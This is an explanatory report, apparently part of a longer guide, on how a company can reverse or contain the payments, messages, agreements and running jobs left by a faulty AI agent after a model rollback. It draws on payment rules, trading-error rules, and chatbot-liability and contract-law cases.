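Whether the hold is worthwhile depends on how often it prevents a loss. Suppose one payment in a thousand is found to be wrong while still in the queue, and the company would otherwise have lost the full $500. The hold then saves an average of 50 cents per payment, so it is worthwhile if a four-hour delay costs less than that. The delay costs almost nothing for an invoice due in 30 days, but it may cost more than 50 cents for a refund to a customer who is already angry.

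Delays add up when each step needs the result of the one before. An agent that has to pay a deposit and receive a confirmation before ordering materials can't place the order if it has only been told that its payment is queued. If three such steps each wait four hours, a job that would have taken minutes takes twelve hours.

Some tasks can't wait. A customer in a live chat expects an answer within seconds. A share price may change before an order leaves the queue, and the last hotel room may go to someone else. If an agent is blocking a stolen card or removing a leaked password from a public page, a delay gives people more time to misuse the card or password.

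A company can hold different payments for different lengths of time. It could release small payments to regular suppliers after a few minutes and keep large payments to new ones until the next day. But a faulty model could still make many small payments in those few minutes, so the company would also need a limit on the total.

### Undo calls with a deadline

Services could reduce the need for delay by acting immediately and letting the customer undo the action for a limited time. In *NaSh*, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose that services publish, where possible, a matching undo call for each action. Every reply would include the deadline for using the undo call and any other limits. A cloud provider, for example, might let a customer undo an action without refunding its cost.

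A service that relies on others would pass on the earliest of their deadlines for undoing an action. Suppose a travel site books a flight that can be cancelled within 24 hours and a hotel that can be cancelled within three days. The site would tell the agent that the whole trip can be undone within 24 hours.

Gyawali and colleagues suggest something similar for files. Their system, NaSh, would change the real file at once, so that other programs can use the new version, and save the old version separately. The user could go back to the old version until she discarded it or the disk filled up. Cordon instead keeps the new version private until the end of the task. This prevents anyone from relying on a mistake, while NaSh lets people keep working but may leave them with conflicts to resolve later.

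After a model rollback, the company could use published deadlines to deal first with the agents' actions that are about to become permanent, and to see which deadlines had already passed. However, NaSh is a proposal without measurements, and it depends on services that may have little reason to cooperate. A hotel that earns money from cancellation fees may not want to make cancelling easier.

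## Who can reverse a payment or a trade made by an agent?

Every payment system has a point of finality, after which its rules no longer let the payer cancel a payment. An instant transfer reaches that point within seconds. After that, the payer can recover the money only through a right to dispute the payment, the recipient's cooperation, or a refund from a bank that should not have sent it.

| Payment | Who starts the reversal | Grounds | Deadline | Must the recipient agree? |
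|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Cardholder, through the bank that issued the card | Fraud, wrong charge, goods missing or not as described | Usually 120 days | No, but the merchant can contest it |
| US batch transfer (ACH) | Sender, through its bank | Duplicate, wrong recipient, wrong amount or wrong date | Five banking days after settlement | No, but the account must still hold the money |
| Euro transfer (SEPA), batch or instant | Sender's bank | Duplicate or technical error | Ten business days | Usually |
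| | Sender's bank | Fraud, or another reason the sender gives | 13 months | Usually |
| US instant transfer (FedNow) | Sender's bank | Any, but only as a request | None | Yes, or at least its bank |
| US wire | Sender, through its bank | Unauthorised, duplicate, too large, or sent to someone not owed the money | No fixed date | Its bank must |
| Stablecoin | Recipient | Any | None | Yes |

### Cards

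A cardholder can dispute a payment by asking the bank that issued the card to take the money back from the merchant's bank, which is called a chargeback. Visa and Mastercard usually allow 120 days to do this, counted from the expected delivery date if goods never arrive. The merchant can send evidence that the charge was valid, and if the two banks still disagree, the card network decides.

The deadline is generous, but the grounds mainly cover theft and merchants' mistakes, so they fit an agent's mistakes badly. If the company's agent orders 500 lamps instead of 50 and the merchant delivers 500, the merchant has made no mistake. The company can ask it to take back 450, and many merchants would, perhaps for a restocking fee. But telling the bank that a thief had used the card would be a false claim.

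US consumers have legal rights on top of the networks' rules. Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, gives them 60 days from the first statement showing a billing error to dispute it in writing, and limits their liability for unauthorised use to $50. Businesses get the $50 limit but not the right to dispute billing errors, and a company with ten or more employee cards from one bank can agree to give up the limit.

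Merchants have no equivalent of a customer's chargeback. If a shop's agent refunds the wrong customer, the shop may be able to cancel the refund in the first few hours. After that, it has to ask the customer to pay again.

### Bank transfers and wires

US banks collect ACH transfers into batches and send them several times each working day. An agent's payment may still be at the company's bank an hour later, and the bank may be able to remove it from the batch. After settlement, the rules of Nacha, which governs ACH, let the sender reverse a payment that was a duplicate or that had a recipient or amount the sender did not intend. The recipient doesn't have to consent, but the recipient's bank can reject the reversal if the account is empty.

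ACH therefore allows far less time than a card does, but it covers the sender's own mistakes, which are the ones that matter after a model rollback. The word "intend" may exclude some of those mistakes, though. If the agent used the wrong supplier's account number, the company clearly didn't intend that payment. A reversal is harder to justify if a fake invoice fooled the agent, because the money went where the agent sent it. In that case, the company's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money. The recipient's bank must answer within ten banking days, but it can refuse.

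Under SEPA, Europe's shared system for transfers in euros, the recipient's bank has 15 business days to answer a recall and normally asks its customer first. Under PSD2, the EU's current payment services law, a payer generally can't revoke an order once their bank has received it. If the payer gave the wrong account number, their bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money but doesn't have to refund it.

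Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, covers wire transfers in the US. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) notes that it also covers some instant payments. A sender can cancel an order if the notice arrives in time for the sender's bank to act on it. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the payment, a cancellation needs that bank's agreement and one of the grounds in the table. The recipient's bank then has to recover the money from its own customer, so it has little reason to agree unless that customer also agrees. The sender may also have to pay that bank's expenses, including legal fees.

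FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment system, falls under the same article but completes a payment in seconds, which leaves no useful time to cancel. The sender's bank can ask for the money back through FedNow, but the recipient's bank can refuse.

### Stablecoins

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. It moves on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single bank controls. The sender can sometimes replace a transfer with another that offers a higher fee, but only in the seconds or minutes before the ledger records it. After that, only whoever controls the receiving wallet can send the tokens back.

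The issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze tokens in a wallet, but they generally do so for courts and police, not for a customer who has paid the wrong person $500. Freezing only stops the recipient from spending the tokens, and returning their value to the payer takes a further step.

### Is a payment unauthorised if the customer authorised only the agent?

Banks have to refund many payments that their customers did not authorise. A payer might therefore argue that she authorised the agent but not this purchase.

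Under Regulation E, which covers US consumers' bank accounts, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. FBT Gibbons, a law firm, points out that this definition was written for transactions that a consumer either authorised or didn't. Worldpay, a payment processor, sees no framework for a customer who asked an agent for something cheap and got something expensive.

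A consumer probably can't reverse her agent's payment by arguing that she didn't authorise it. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law presumes that she authorised a transfer if she gave the agent her credentials, even if the agent went beyond what she intended. She can tell her bank that the agent is no longer authorised to make payments, but this protects her only from later ones. The presumption may not cover AI, because Regulation E refers to a "person" who receives the credentials, and software is neither a human being nor an organisation. That may not help her, though, because if the agent is only a tool, the bank can argue that she made the payment herself.

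Regulation E also makes banks responsible for "incorrect" transfers. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns that banks may unintentionally end up covering agents' mistakes. But a customer's argument that a transfer was "incorrect" seems weak when the bank sent exactly the amount the agent requested to the account it named.

She has slightly more protection if she paid by credit card. Regulation Z treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably includes an agent that exceeded its instructions. But a cardholder can dispute the charge for goods that she did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. If the agent ordered the wrong lamp and she refuses the delivery, she may have grounds for a dispute without showing that the payment was unauthorised.

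A business has less protection than a consumer. Under Article 4A, a company is bound by a payment order if it authorised the order under the ordinary law of agency. It usually bears the loss from an unauthorised order too, if its bank checked the order with a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. An agent using the company's real credentials passes that check, whichever model version it runs on.

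EU law protects the payer somewhat more. Under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the agreed way. The bank has to prove this, and showing that the right credentials were used is not always enough. A consumer has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, but businesses can agree to weaker terms. PSD2 dates from 2015 and does not mention AI agents.

Regulators had not settled the question by late 2026. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling chargebacks, reports that no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK was written for purchases by agents. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, finds no guidance on who is responsible if an agent orders too much or pays the wrong merchant. In testimony published by Rep. Foster's office, a representative of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, urged Congress and regulators to consider what should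 happen when an agent makes a payment it wasn't authorised to make. Criminals may also now deceive an agent without ever contacting its user. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a London think tank, argues that regulation has not caught up with this kind of fraud.

FBT Gibbons expects the card networks' private rules to determine how such disputes are classified long before courts or legislatures do. The networks have started with identifying agents and limiting risk. Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, reports that Visa and Mastercard have released products for managing agent risk and are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. Mastercard is also preparing for agents that overspend, according to Umoh, in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending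 spree?*

A bank can know which agent paid without knowing what the customer wanted. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference in November, says that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

### What a signed mandate proves

Google's payment protocol for agents, AP2, tries to supply the missing evidence. Its main tool is the mandate, a digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps:

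1. The merchant signs the order that the agent has put together.
2. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy that order.
3. A payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for it.
4. Each side returns a signed receipt saying whether it accepted the mandate.

Both mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the order. If anyone changes the order afterwards, the code no longer matches.

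In the direct mode, the user sees the finished order and approves it. In the autonomous mode, she approves limits beforehand, and the agent later signs for a particular order with its own key. The merchant and the company that supplies the card details must check the order and payment against her limits and refuse them if they fall outside those limits.

Suppose a user wants a reading lamp and signs a mandate for one lamp costing up to $60. If the agent buys a $90 lamp, she has a strong case for reversing the payment, because the mandate shows that the merchant should have refused the order. If the agent buys a $55 lava lamp, the order is within her limits, so the mandate is evidence against her and counts for more than anything she told the agent about wanting to read in bed.

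AP2's FAQ presents mandates as a safeguard against purchases that a model has hallucinated. In the direct mode, they are a good safeguard if the user reads the order before approving it. In the autonomous mode, the protection depends on how strict the limits are, and the agent writes those limits. The user approves them on a screen that must run on ordinary software, not a language model, so the agent can't misdescribe them there, but the user still has to notice anything the agent left out.

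A mandate is evidence and does not itself entitle anyone to a refund. The AP2 specification does not cover how disputes are resolved or how long companies must keep the records. A card network, a bank or a court still has to decide who pays.

### The invented company's payments

The invented company's agents made 360 payments before the rollback, with no hold period. Suppose that 200 were card purchases, 100 were ACH transfers, 50 went through FedNow and 10 were in stablecoins. Suppose also that a tenth of each kind were wrong and that every payment was for $500:

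| Payment | Total | Wrong | Amount | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 200 | 20 | $10,000 | Ask merchants for refunds, and dispute any charge that fits the networks' grounds |
| ACH transfer | 100 | 10 | $5,000 | Have the bank stop unsent payments, and reverse the rest within five banking days |
| FedNow | 50 | 5 | $2,500 | Have the bank request the money back |
| Stablecoin | 10 | 1 | $500 | Ask the owner of the wallet, if the company knows who it is |
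| **Total** | **360** | **36** | **$18,000** | |

The company should call its bank first, because some of the ACH transfers may not have left yet and the recipients of the instant payments can spend the money at any moment. The card disputes can wait for days, although canceling an order is easier before the merchant ships it.

The company has a right to reverse its own mistakes only for the ten ACH transfers, and a reversal fails if the recipient has emptied the account. Recovering the other $13,000 depends mostly on whether the recipients are willing to return it. They may well have a legal duty to do so if nobody owed them the money, but suing to recover $500 would probably cost more than that.

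Nacha allows reversals only for specific errors, so the company can't save time by reversing all 100 ACH transfers. Doing so would also take back money that 90 of the suppliers were owed. Someone has to pick out the ten wrong payments within five banking days. That should be manageable if the company noticed the fault after five hours, but not if it first heard of it from a supplier's reminder a month later.

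### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US firm that passed customers' orders to stock exchanges, provides a much larger example of automated mistakes that nobody could simply cancel. The account and figures below come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had not deleted. In 2005, Knight had moved the part that counted how many shares had already changed hands, and had not tested Power Peg again.

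On 1 August, customers' orders reached the eighth server and set off Power Peg. Without a working count, the server kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. Knight's staff couldn't find the cause, so they removed the new code from the other seven servers, where it had been working correctly. This rolled those servers back to a version that still contained the faulty Power Peg code, and they began sending the same flood of orders.

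In about 45 minutes, the fault turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The New York Stock Exchange examined trades in about 140 stocks and cancelled them in only six, according to Rexrode (2012), in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*. One of the six was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14. The exchange let trades in Harley-Davidson, which fell 12%, stand. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, later defended the decision not to go beyond the existing rules, saying in Financial Planning's *Schapiro* that there was no good reason to spread the losses from Knight's technology mistakes across the market. Cancelling more trades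 would have moved some of those losses to firms and investors who had not caused the fault.

### When an exchange cancels a trade

US exchanges can cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, but they judge it by its price, not by whether the trader intended it. At the time of Knight's losses, a trade usually qualified if its price was at least 10% away from a reference price for shares costing up to $25, 5% for those up to $50, and 3% for those above that. The limits were wider when an event affected many stocks at once, so a 12% fall was not enough.

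The rules have since become stricter. Exchanges now use price bands, which stop a share from trading too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. A proposal by the New York Stock Exchange in the Federal Register (2022) lets nearly every trade inside the bands stand during normal hours. There are a few exceptions:

- The bands don't apply to the security or the trade, as with warrants and the opening auction.
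- A fault at the exchange lets a trade through outside the bands.
- The exchange calculated the bands from a wrong starting price. For example, a company merges every ten of its shares into one, so that a $5 share should become a $50 share, but the new share opens at $5.

There are no bands outside normal hours, so exchanges still review trades by price. Nasdaq will also do this in its new night session, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC* (2026), which approves trading for 23 hours a day. Exchange rules filed with the SEC require a request for review within 30 minutes of the trade.

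These rules do little for the deployer of a faulty agent. If the agent buys 10,000 shares in the wrong company at the market price, the price is not erroneous, so the trade stands and the deployer can only sell the shares. Even if the agent trades at an erroneous price outside normal hours, a deployer that takes five hours to notice the fault has missed the 30-minute deadline.

### Quoine v B2C2

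Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and had the technical power to reverse any trade on it. The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns Quoine's use of that power.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed most of the buy and sell orders on its exchange. The program could no longer fetch outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders for trades between the currencies ether and bitcoin. By 19 April, few orders were left. The exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at whatever price was on offer.

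Much of that ether came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software also ran without human involvement. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the software could keep running when it had too little market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine noticed the next day, cancelled the trades and moved the money back.

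B2C2 sued and won. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible", and the court found nothing in the contract that let Quoine cancel trades on its own authority. A risk statement on Quoine's website said it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the trial judge held that the statement was not part of the contract. On appeal, a majority of four judges upheld B2C2's claim, according to Fountain Court (2020), a set of London barristers. The price of bitcoin had since risen so far that the trial judge thought returning the coins would be too hard on Quoine, so B2C2 was left with a claim for damages instead.

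An online marketplace that finds a faulty agent among its users could easily make Quoine's mistake, because it controls the ledger, the error is obvious, and the losing side is pressing it to act, as one of the two customers pressed Quoine. If its terms don't allow a reversal, it needs a court order or the consent of the user who gained from the error.

Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price. The trial judge assessed B2C2's knowledge by what its programmer knew when he wrote the software, and found that he did not know of any such mistake. The Court of Appeal agreed that there was no mistake that could undo the trades. It relied on the software being deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. A language model's developer can't foresee its answers in that way, so a court may need a different test for whether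 an AI agent's trade is binding.

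## Can sent messages, published information and agreements be withdrawn?

A company can take back a message only while it is waiting to be sent or is still in a mailbox the company controls. It can usually withdraw an offer until the other side accepts. To get out of the agreement after that, it needs the other side's consent, a term in the contract or a legal ground, and most of those grounds protect the other side.

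### Delayed sending and recall

Gmail's "Undo Send" holds an email for 5 to 30 seconds, and if the sender cancels in that time, the email is never sent. This helps a person who spots a missing attachment, but people rarely watch an agent's outbox that closely, and a program that sends mail directly usually bypasses the delay.

The invented company could have its harness hold messages for longer, as it could with payments. If the harness held them for two hours and staff stopped the queue when they discovered the fault, half of the 900 messages would not have been sent. Live chats would have to be exempt from the hold.

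Recalling an email means trying to delete it after delivery. Microsoft's recall feature works only within an organisation, where the same mail system holds both the sender's and the recipient's mailboxes. Its cloud version can delete even messages the recipient has read. Once an email has reached another organisation, the sender can only ask the recipient to delete it. Some chat services let a sender delete a message for everyone, because one company runs the service for both sides, but the recipient may already have taken a screenshot.

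Deleting the text also doesn't undo what the reader learned or did in response. If an agent gives a customer the wrong delivery date and she takes that day off work, recalling the message doesn't give her the day back. If the reader is another company's agent, it may have acted on the message within seconds.

Recalling a message does not necessarily change its legal effect. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 US states have adopted, a message normally counts as received once it enters the system the recipient uses for such messages, even if nobody has read it. The Act's official comments compare recalling a received message to removing a letter from someone's mailbox, and leave the legal consequences to other law.

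### Leaked passwords and keys

If an agent puts a password or an access key in an email, the company can make the leaked copy useless by changing the password or replacing the key. To replace a key, it creates a new one, moves its programs over to it and then switches off the old one. If someone is already misusing the old key, the company should switch it off first, even though some programs will stop working for a while. It also has to end any sessions opened with the leaked password, because these may stay open after the password changes.

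Replacing a leaked credential is better than trying to recall it because the company doesn't have to find every copy. This matters most when an agent publishes a key in a public code repository. Automated programs scan public repositories for keys, and deleting the key from the repository doesn't remove it from copies people have already downloaded.

Replacing a key doesn't undo what anyone did with it while it worked, so the company has to check its access records for that period. If a stranger used the key to copy the customer database, the company also has a leak of personal data.

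### Personal data

A customer can't replace their medical history after it has been sent to a stranger. The company can ask the recipient to delete the message and confirm that it's gone. Most recipients will probably cooperate, but the company can't verify the deletion, and a copy may survive in a forgotten backup.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the affected people without undue delay. The warning lets them look out for fraud or change their account details, but it doesn't bring the data back.

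If the agent published the data, the company can take down the page and ask search engines to remove it from their results. If the company has to erase the data, it must also take reasonable steps to tell other organisations handling the data that the person wants it deleted. It can't force them to comply, and the regulation doesn't apply to a private individual who keeps a copy for purely personal use.

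### When an agent's word binds the company

In law, an agent has traditionally been a person who acts for someone else. Software isn't a legal person, so lawmakers have mostly treated its actions as those of whoever uses it. Section 14 of UETA lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. In *Agentic...Zombies?*, the contracts scholar Hoffman reads this section as making the agent's acts legally those of its deployer.

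The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025), reaches the same result, but it has legal force only where a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to perform it, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

A company may be bound by a deal it never allowed its agent to make. Suppose it limits its sales agent to discounts of 10%, and a faulty version offers a customer 30%. The agent lacked what lawyers call actual authority, but *The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains that it may have had apparent authority, which depends on what the company led customers to believe. According to McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024), anything that presents a chatbot as an official way to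 deal with the company makes apparent authority more likely. A customer who sees 30% off in the shop's own chat window has good reason to believe it, though she would have much less reason to believe 99% off.

Rolling back the model afterwards doesn't undo an agreement, because the agreement depends on the situation when the customer accepted. A shop that dismisses a salesman still has to honour the contracts he signed. Replacing the model may show that the company acted responsibly once it knew about the fault, but it doesn't change who made the agreement.

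### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of the date on his ticket, even if he had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and Air Canada then refused him the reduced fare.

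In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. This didn't settle his claim, and he had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer.

The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because he was its customer.
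2. The chatbot's statement was misleading.
3. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, since he had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another.
5. He lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what he had paid and the reduced fare, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total the tribunal used, so the award seems to be C$10 too low.)

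The tribunal compensated Moffatt for relying on a false statement by Air Canada's chatbot. It didn't enforce a contract, though people often describe the case as making the airline keep its chatbot's promise. The difference hardly mattered here, but it would have if the chatbot had promised him free flights for life. A contract would have entitled him to the flights, while damages for misrepresentation would have covered only what he lost by believing the promise.

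### Decisions from 2025 and 2026

A German court has since considered the case of a company that fixed its chatbot. Aesthetify is a cosmetic treatment business run by two doctors. In April 2025 its chatbot told someone that the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they weren't. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which later published the judgment, complained. Aesthetify immediately switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction and a word filter so that it couldn't repeat the claim.

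On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the chatbot's answers were Aesthetify's own commercial conduct. Because Aesthetify had fixed the chatbot without difficulty, the court reasoned, the company must have had enough control over it all along. The repair didn't remove the risk of repetition, because Aesthetify had not signed an undertaking to stop making the claims, backed by a penalty. The case concerned misleading advertising, not a contract, and the ruling wasn't final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

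A Munich court reached the same conclusion about published text in LG München I (2026). It held that the AI summaries above a search engine's results are the operator's own content, so the operator is directly liable if they contain false claims about a company.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in December 2025. A man named Liang had asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university and received wrong information. When he objected, it replied, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (City News Service, *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*). Liang sued the operator for 9,999 yuan and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the court found no sign that the operator had used the chatbot to express an intention to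 pay compensation, and held that Liang couldn't reasonably rely on such a promise because these systems are so unpredictable.

The Hamm court thought that many consumers place special trust in a machine's answer, so the two courts disagree about what people can reasonably believe. But the facts also differ, because Aesthetify used its chatbot to talk to customers about its own services, while Liang's chatbot answered questions on any subject, carried prominent warnings and offered money that nobody at the company had mentioned. The invented company's agent is much closer to Aesthetify's chatbot when it quotes a price for a lamp.

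None of these cases concerned an agreement that an AI agent had negotiated. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no US decision like the Canadian and German ones as of June 2026. It notes that a 2025 California law stops civil defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In August 2026 a US appeals court ruled on an AI shopping agent that worked through its customer's account, but the ruling concerned access to a retailer's computers and left contract claims open, according to Ballard Spahr (2026).

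### Ways out of an agreement

The main rules protect different parties:

| Rule | Whom it protects | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent authority | The other party | The company led it to trust the agent |
| Mistake | The party that made the mistake | Usually, the other party knew or should have known |
| UETA, section 10 | An individual dealing with a company's agent | She made an error and had no chance to correct it |
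| UNCITRAL Model Law, Article 8 | The agent's deployer | The action was unexpected, and the other party knew or should have known |
| Right of withdrawal | Consumers | Within 14 days for most online purchases in the EU |

US courts generally let a party escape a contract because of its own serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. They don't allow this if the party had accepted the risk of being wrong, and the other side can argue that a deployer who lets an agent sign contracts unsupervised has accepted that risk. Quoine's argument from mistake failed in Singapore because B2C2's programmer had not known of any mistake.

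The main rule in Section 10 of UETA protects a person who makes an error when dealing with a company's agent, rather than a company whose agent makes one. Suppose a customer types 100 lamps when she wants 10, and the shop's agent accepts the order without asking her to confirm it. She can escape the contract if she promptly tells the shop about the error, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the lamps, and hasn't used or benefited from them. If the agent had shown her the order and asked her to confirm it, she would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

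According to the official comments, this protection covers only errors by individuals. When the electronic agent makes the error, the company must rely on another part of the section. If both sides agreed to use a procedure for catching errors and only the company followed it, the company can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake applies.

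UNCITRAL starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of its output. Article 8 of the UN Model Law makes an exception to protect the deployer. The other party can't rely on an action if the deployer could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the deployer didn't expect it.

Suppose the company's agent sells a dealer 500 lamps at $4 each instead of $40. If the dealer paid $40 last month, it should have realised the price was a mistake, and the company can probably refuse to deliver. If the agent had charged $36, the dealer could have taken the price for an ordinary discount, so the sale would stand. Countries can adopt the Model Law without this article, and the parties to a contract can agree on a different rule.

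Consumers in the EU can withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason, usually within 14 days of delivery. If the seller didn't tell them about this right, they have up to another 12 months, so a seller's faulty agent that leaves out the notice extends the period for every customer it serves. Exceptions include made-to-order goods and hotel rooms for fixed dates. Consumers can also use the right when their own shopping agent buys the wrong item. Businesses can't use it, and the US has no general equivalent for online purchases.

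### Who should bear the loss?

James Toomey, who teaches contract law at the University of Iowa, argues against enforcing any agreements between language models. In his example, which Hoffman summarises, one model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepts. Toomey argues that neither model means anything by its words. The usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respect for people's choices, depend on what people think and want, so he sees no reason for a court to enforce the agreement.

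Hoffman accepts this for two models that happen to be exchanging text, but he thinks that in real disputes a company will have put the agent to work, and a supplier may have shipped the widgets. If the company could get out of the agreement by blaming its agent, the supplier would pay for a mistake it couldn't have prevented, and companies would have less reason to supervise their agents. The company also chose the agent and could have capped the size of its orders.

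These arguments are much weaker when the other side could see the error. A dealer who notices that a lamp is mispriced at $4 can prevent the whole loss by asking whether the price is right. If deployers always had to pay, people would have a reason to look for faulty agents, or to talk reliable ones into bad deals. The Hamm court did not decide whether a company is liable for false statements that a user provokes with slanted questions.

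The best compromise seems to be making the deployer pay unless the other side knew or should have known of the error, since this gives both sides a reason to be careful. This rule is harder to apply when both sides use agents. The dealer's agent may have had last month's $40 invoice in its context when it accepted the $4 price, but it's unclear whether that means the dealer "knew" of the error. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to judge the state of mind of a party that uses an automated system, but left the question to judges.

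Businesses that deal with each other regularly can settle such questions in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms drafted for this purpose for the European Law Institute, which had not approved them as of May. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering both voluntary contract terms and the UN Model Law.

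### The company's 900 messages

Suppose that 200 of the company's messages went to colleagues and 700 to outsiders, and that a tenth of each were wrong:

| Wrong messages | Number | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to colleagues | 20 | Recall them, and tell anyone who may have acted on them |
| Wrong facts, such as a delivery date | 55 | Send a correction |
| Promises that break company policy | 12 | Correct them before the customer relies on them, or honour them |
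| Another customer's personal data | 2 | Ask the recipient to delete it, and notify the customer and the authority if required |
| A password | 1 | Replace it |
| **Total** | **90** | |

The company should deal with the password first, because someone could use it at any moment. The promises are also urgent. If Air Canada had corrected its chatbot's answer before Moffatt bought his tickets, he would have had no loss to claim. The company whose agent messaged the 900 recipients shouldn't save time by sending them all a correction, since 810 of them received accurate messages and would then doubt them.

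### The company's 60 agreements

The company should first withdraw any offers that its agents made and nobody has accepted. These aren't among the 60, and withdrawing them usually costs nothing. Suppose it then finds five bad agreements:

| What happened | Who can probably get out |
|---|---|
| The agent sold a dealer 500 lamps at $4 instead of the usual $40 | The company, because the dealer should have seen the error |
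| The agent sold a consumer a lamp for $36 instead of $40 | Only the consumer, if she has a right of withdrawal |
| The agent ordered 500 boxes instead of 50 from a new supplier | Nobody, unless the supplier agrees |
| A customer ordered 100 lamps instead of 10, and the agent skipped the confirmation step | The customer |
| The agent signed a three-year service contract with a clause making the company cover the supplier's losses | Nobody, unless the contract allows it or the supplier agrees |

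The company has a good legal argument for only one of the five. It has to negotiate over the boxes and the service contract, and its best chance is before the supplier ships anything or turns away other work.

The invented company must also avoid approving a bad agreement by accident. Hoffman describes a purchasing agent that completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause like the one in the service contract. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. A principal who knowingly takes the benefit of an unauthorised deal has ratified it, including terms she never read, and a court may not be sympathetic if she avoided finding out. The company should therefore object to the service contract before anyone starts using the service.

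The timing of each agreement also matters. The agents made ten of the 60 after the company discovered the fault, so the company will struggle to argue that it could not have expected mistakes in those ten.

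## What keeps running or happens twice after a rollback?

The invented company's list of 3,600 actions is complete only if everything the faulty model started has stopped. Work that needs no further answer from a model keeps running after a rollback. The restored model can also add to the damage by repeating finished work or following the faulty version's notes.

### What can still act

| What may still act | Why it continues | What stops it |
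|---|---|---|
| A request under way | The faulty model is already writing its reply, and the harness may carry out the tool call in it | Discarding replies from the old version |
| A running command | It is a separate program on the computer | Ending that program and any others it started |
| Queued and scheduled jobs | The queue or timetable starts them, not the model | Pausing the queue and the timetable |
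| A helper agent, started by the main one | It may have its own model setting | Stopping it, or changing that setting |
| An issued credential | The service that accepts it has no link to the model | Revoking it at that service |
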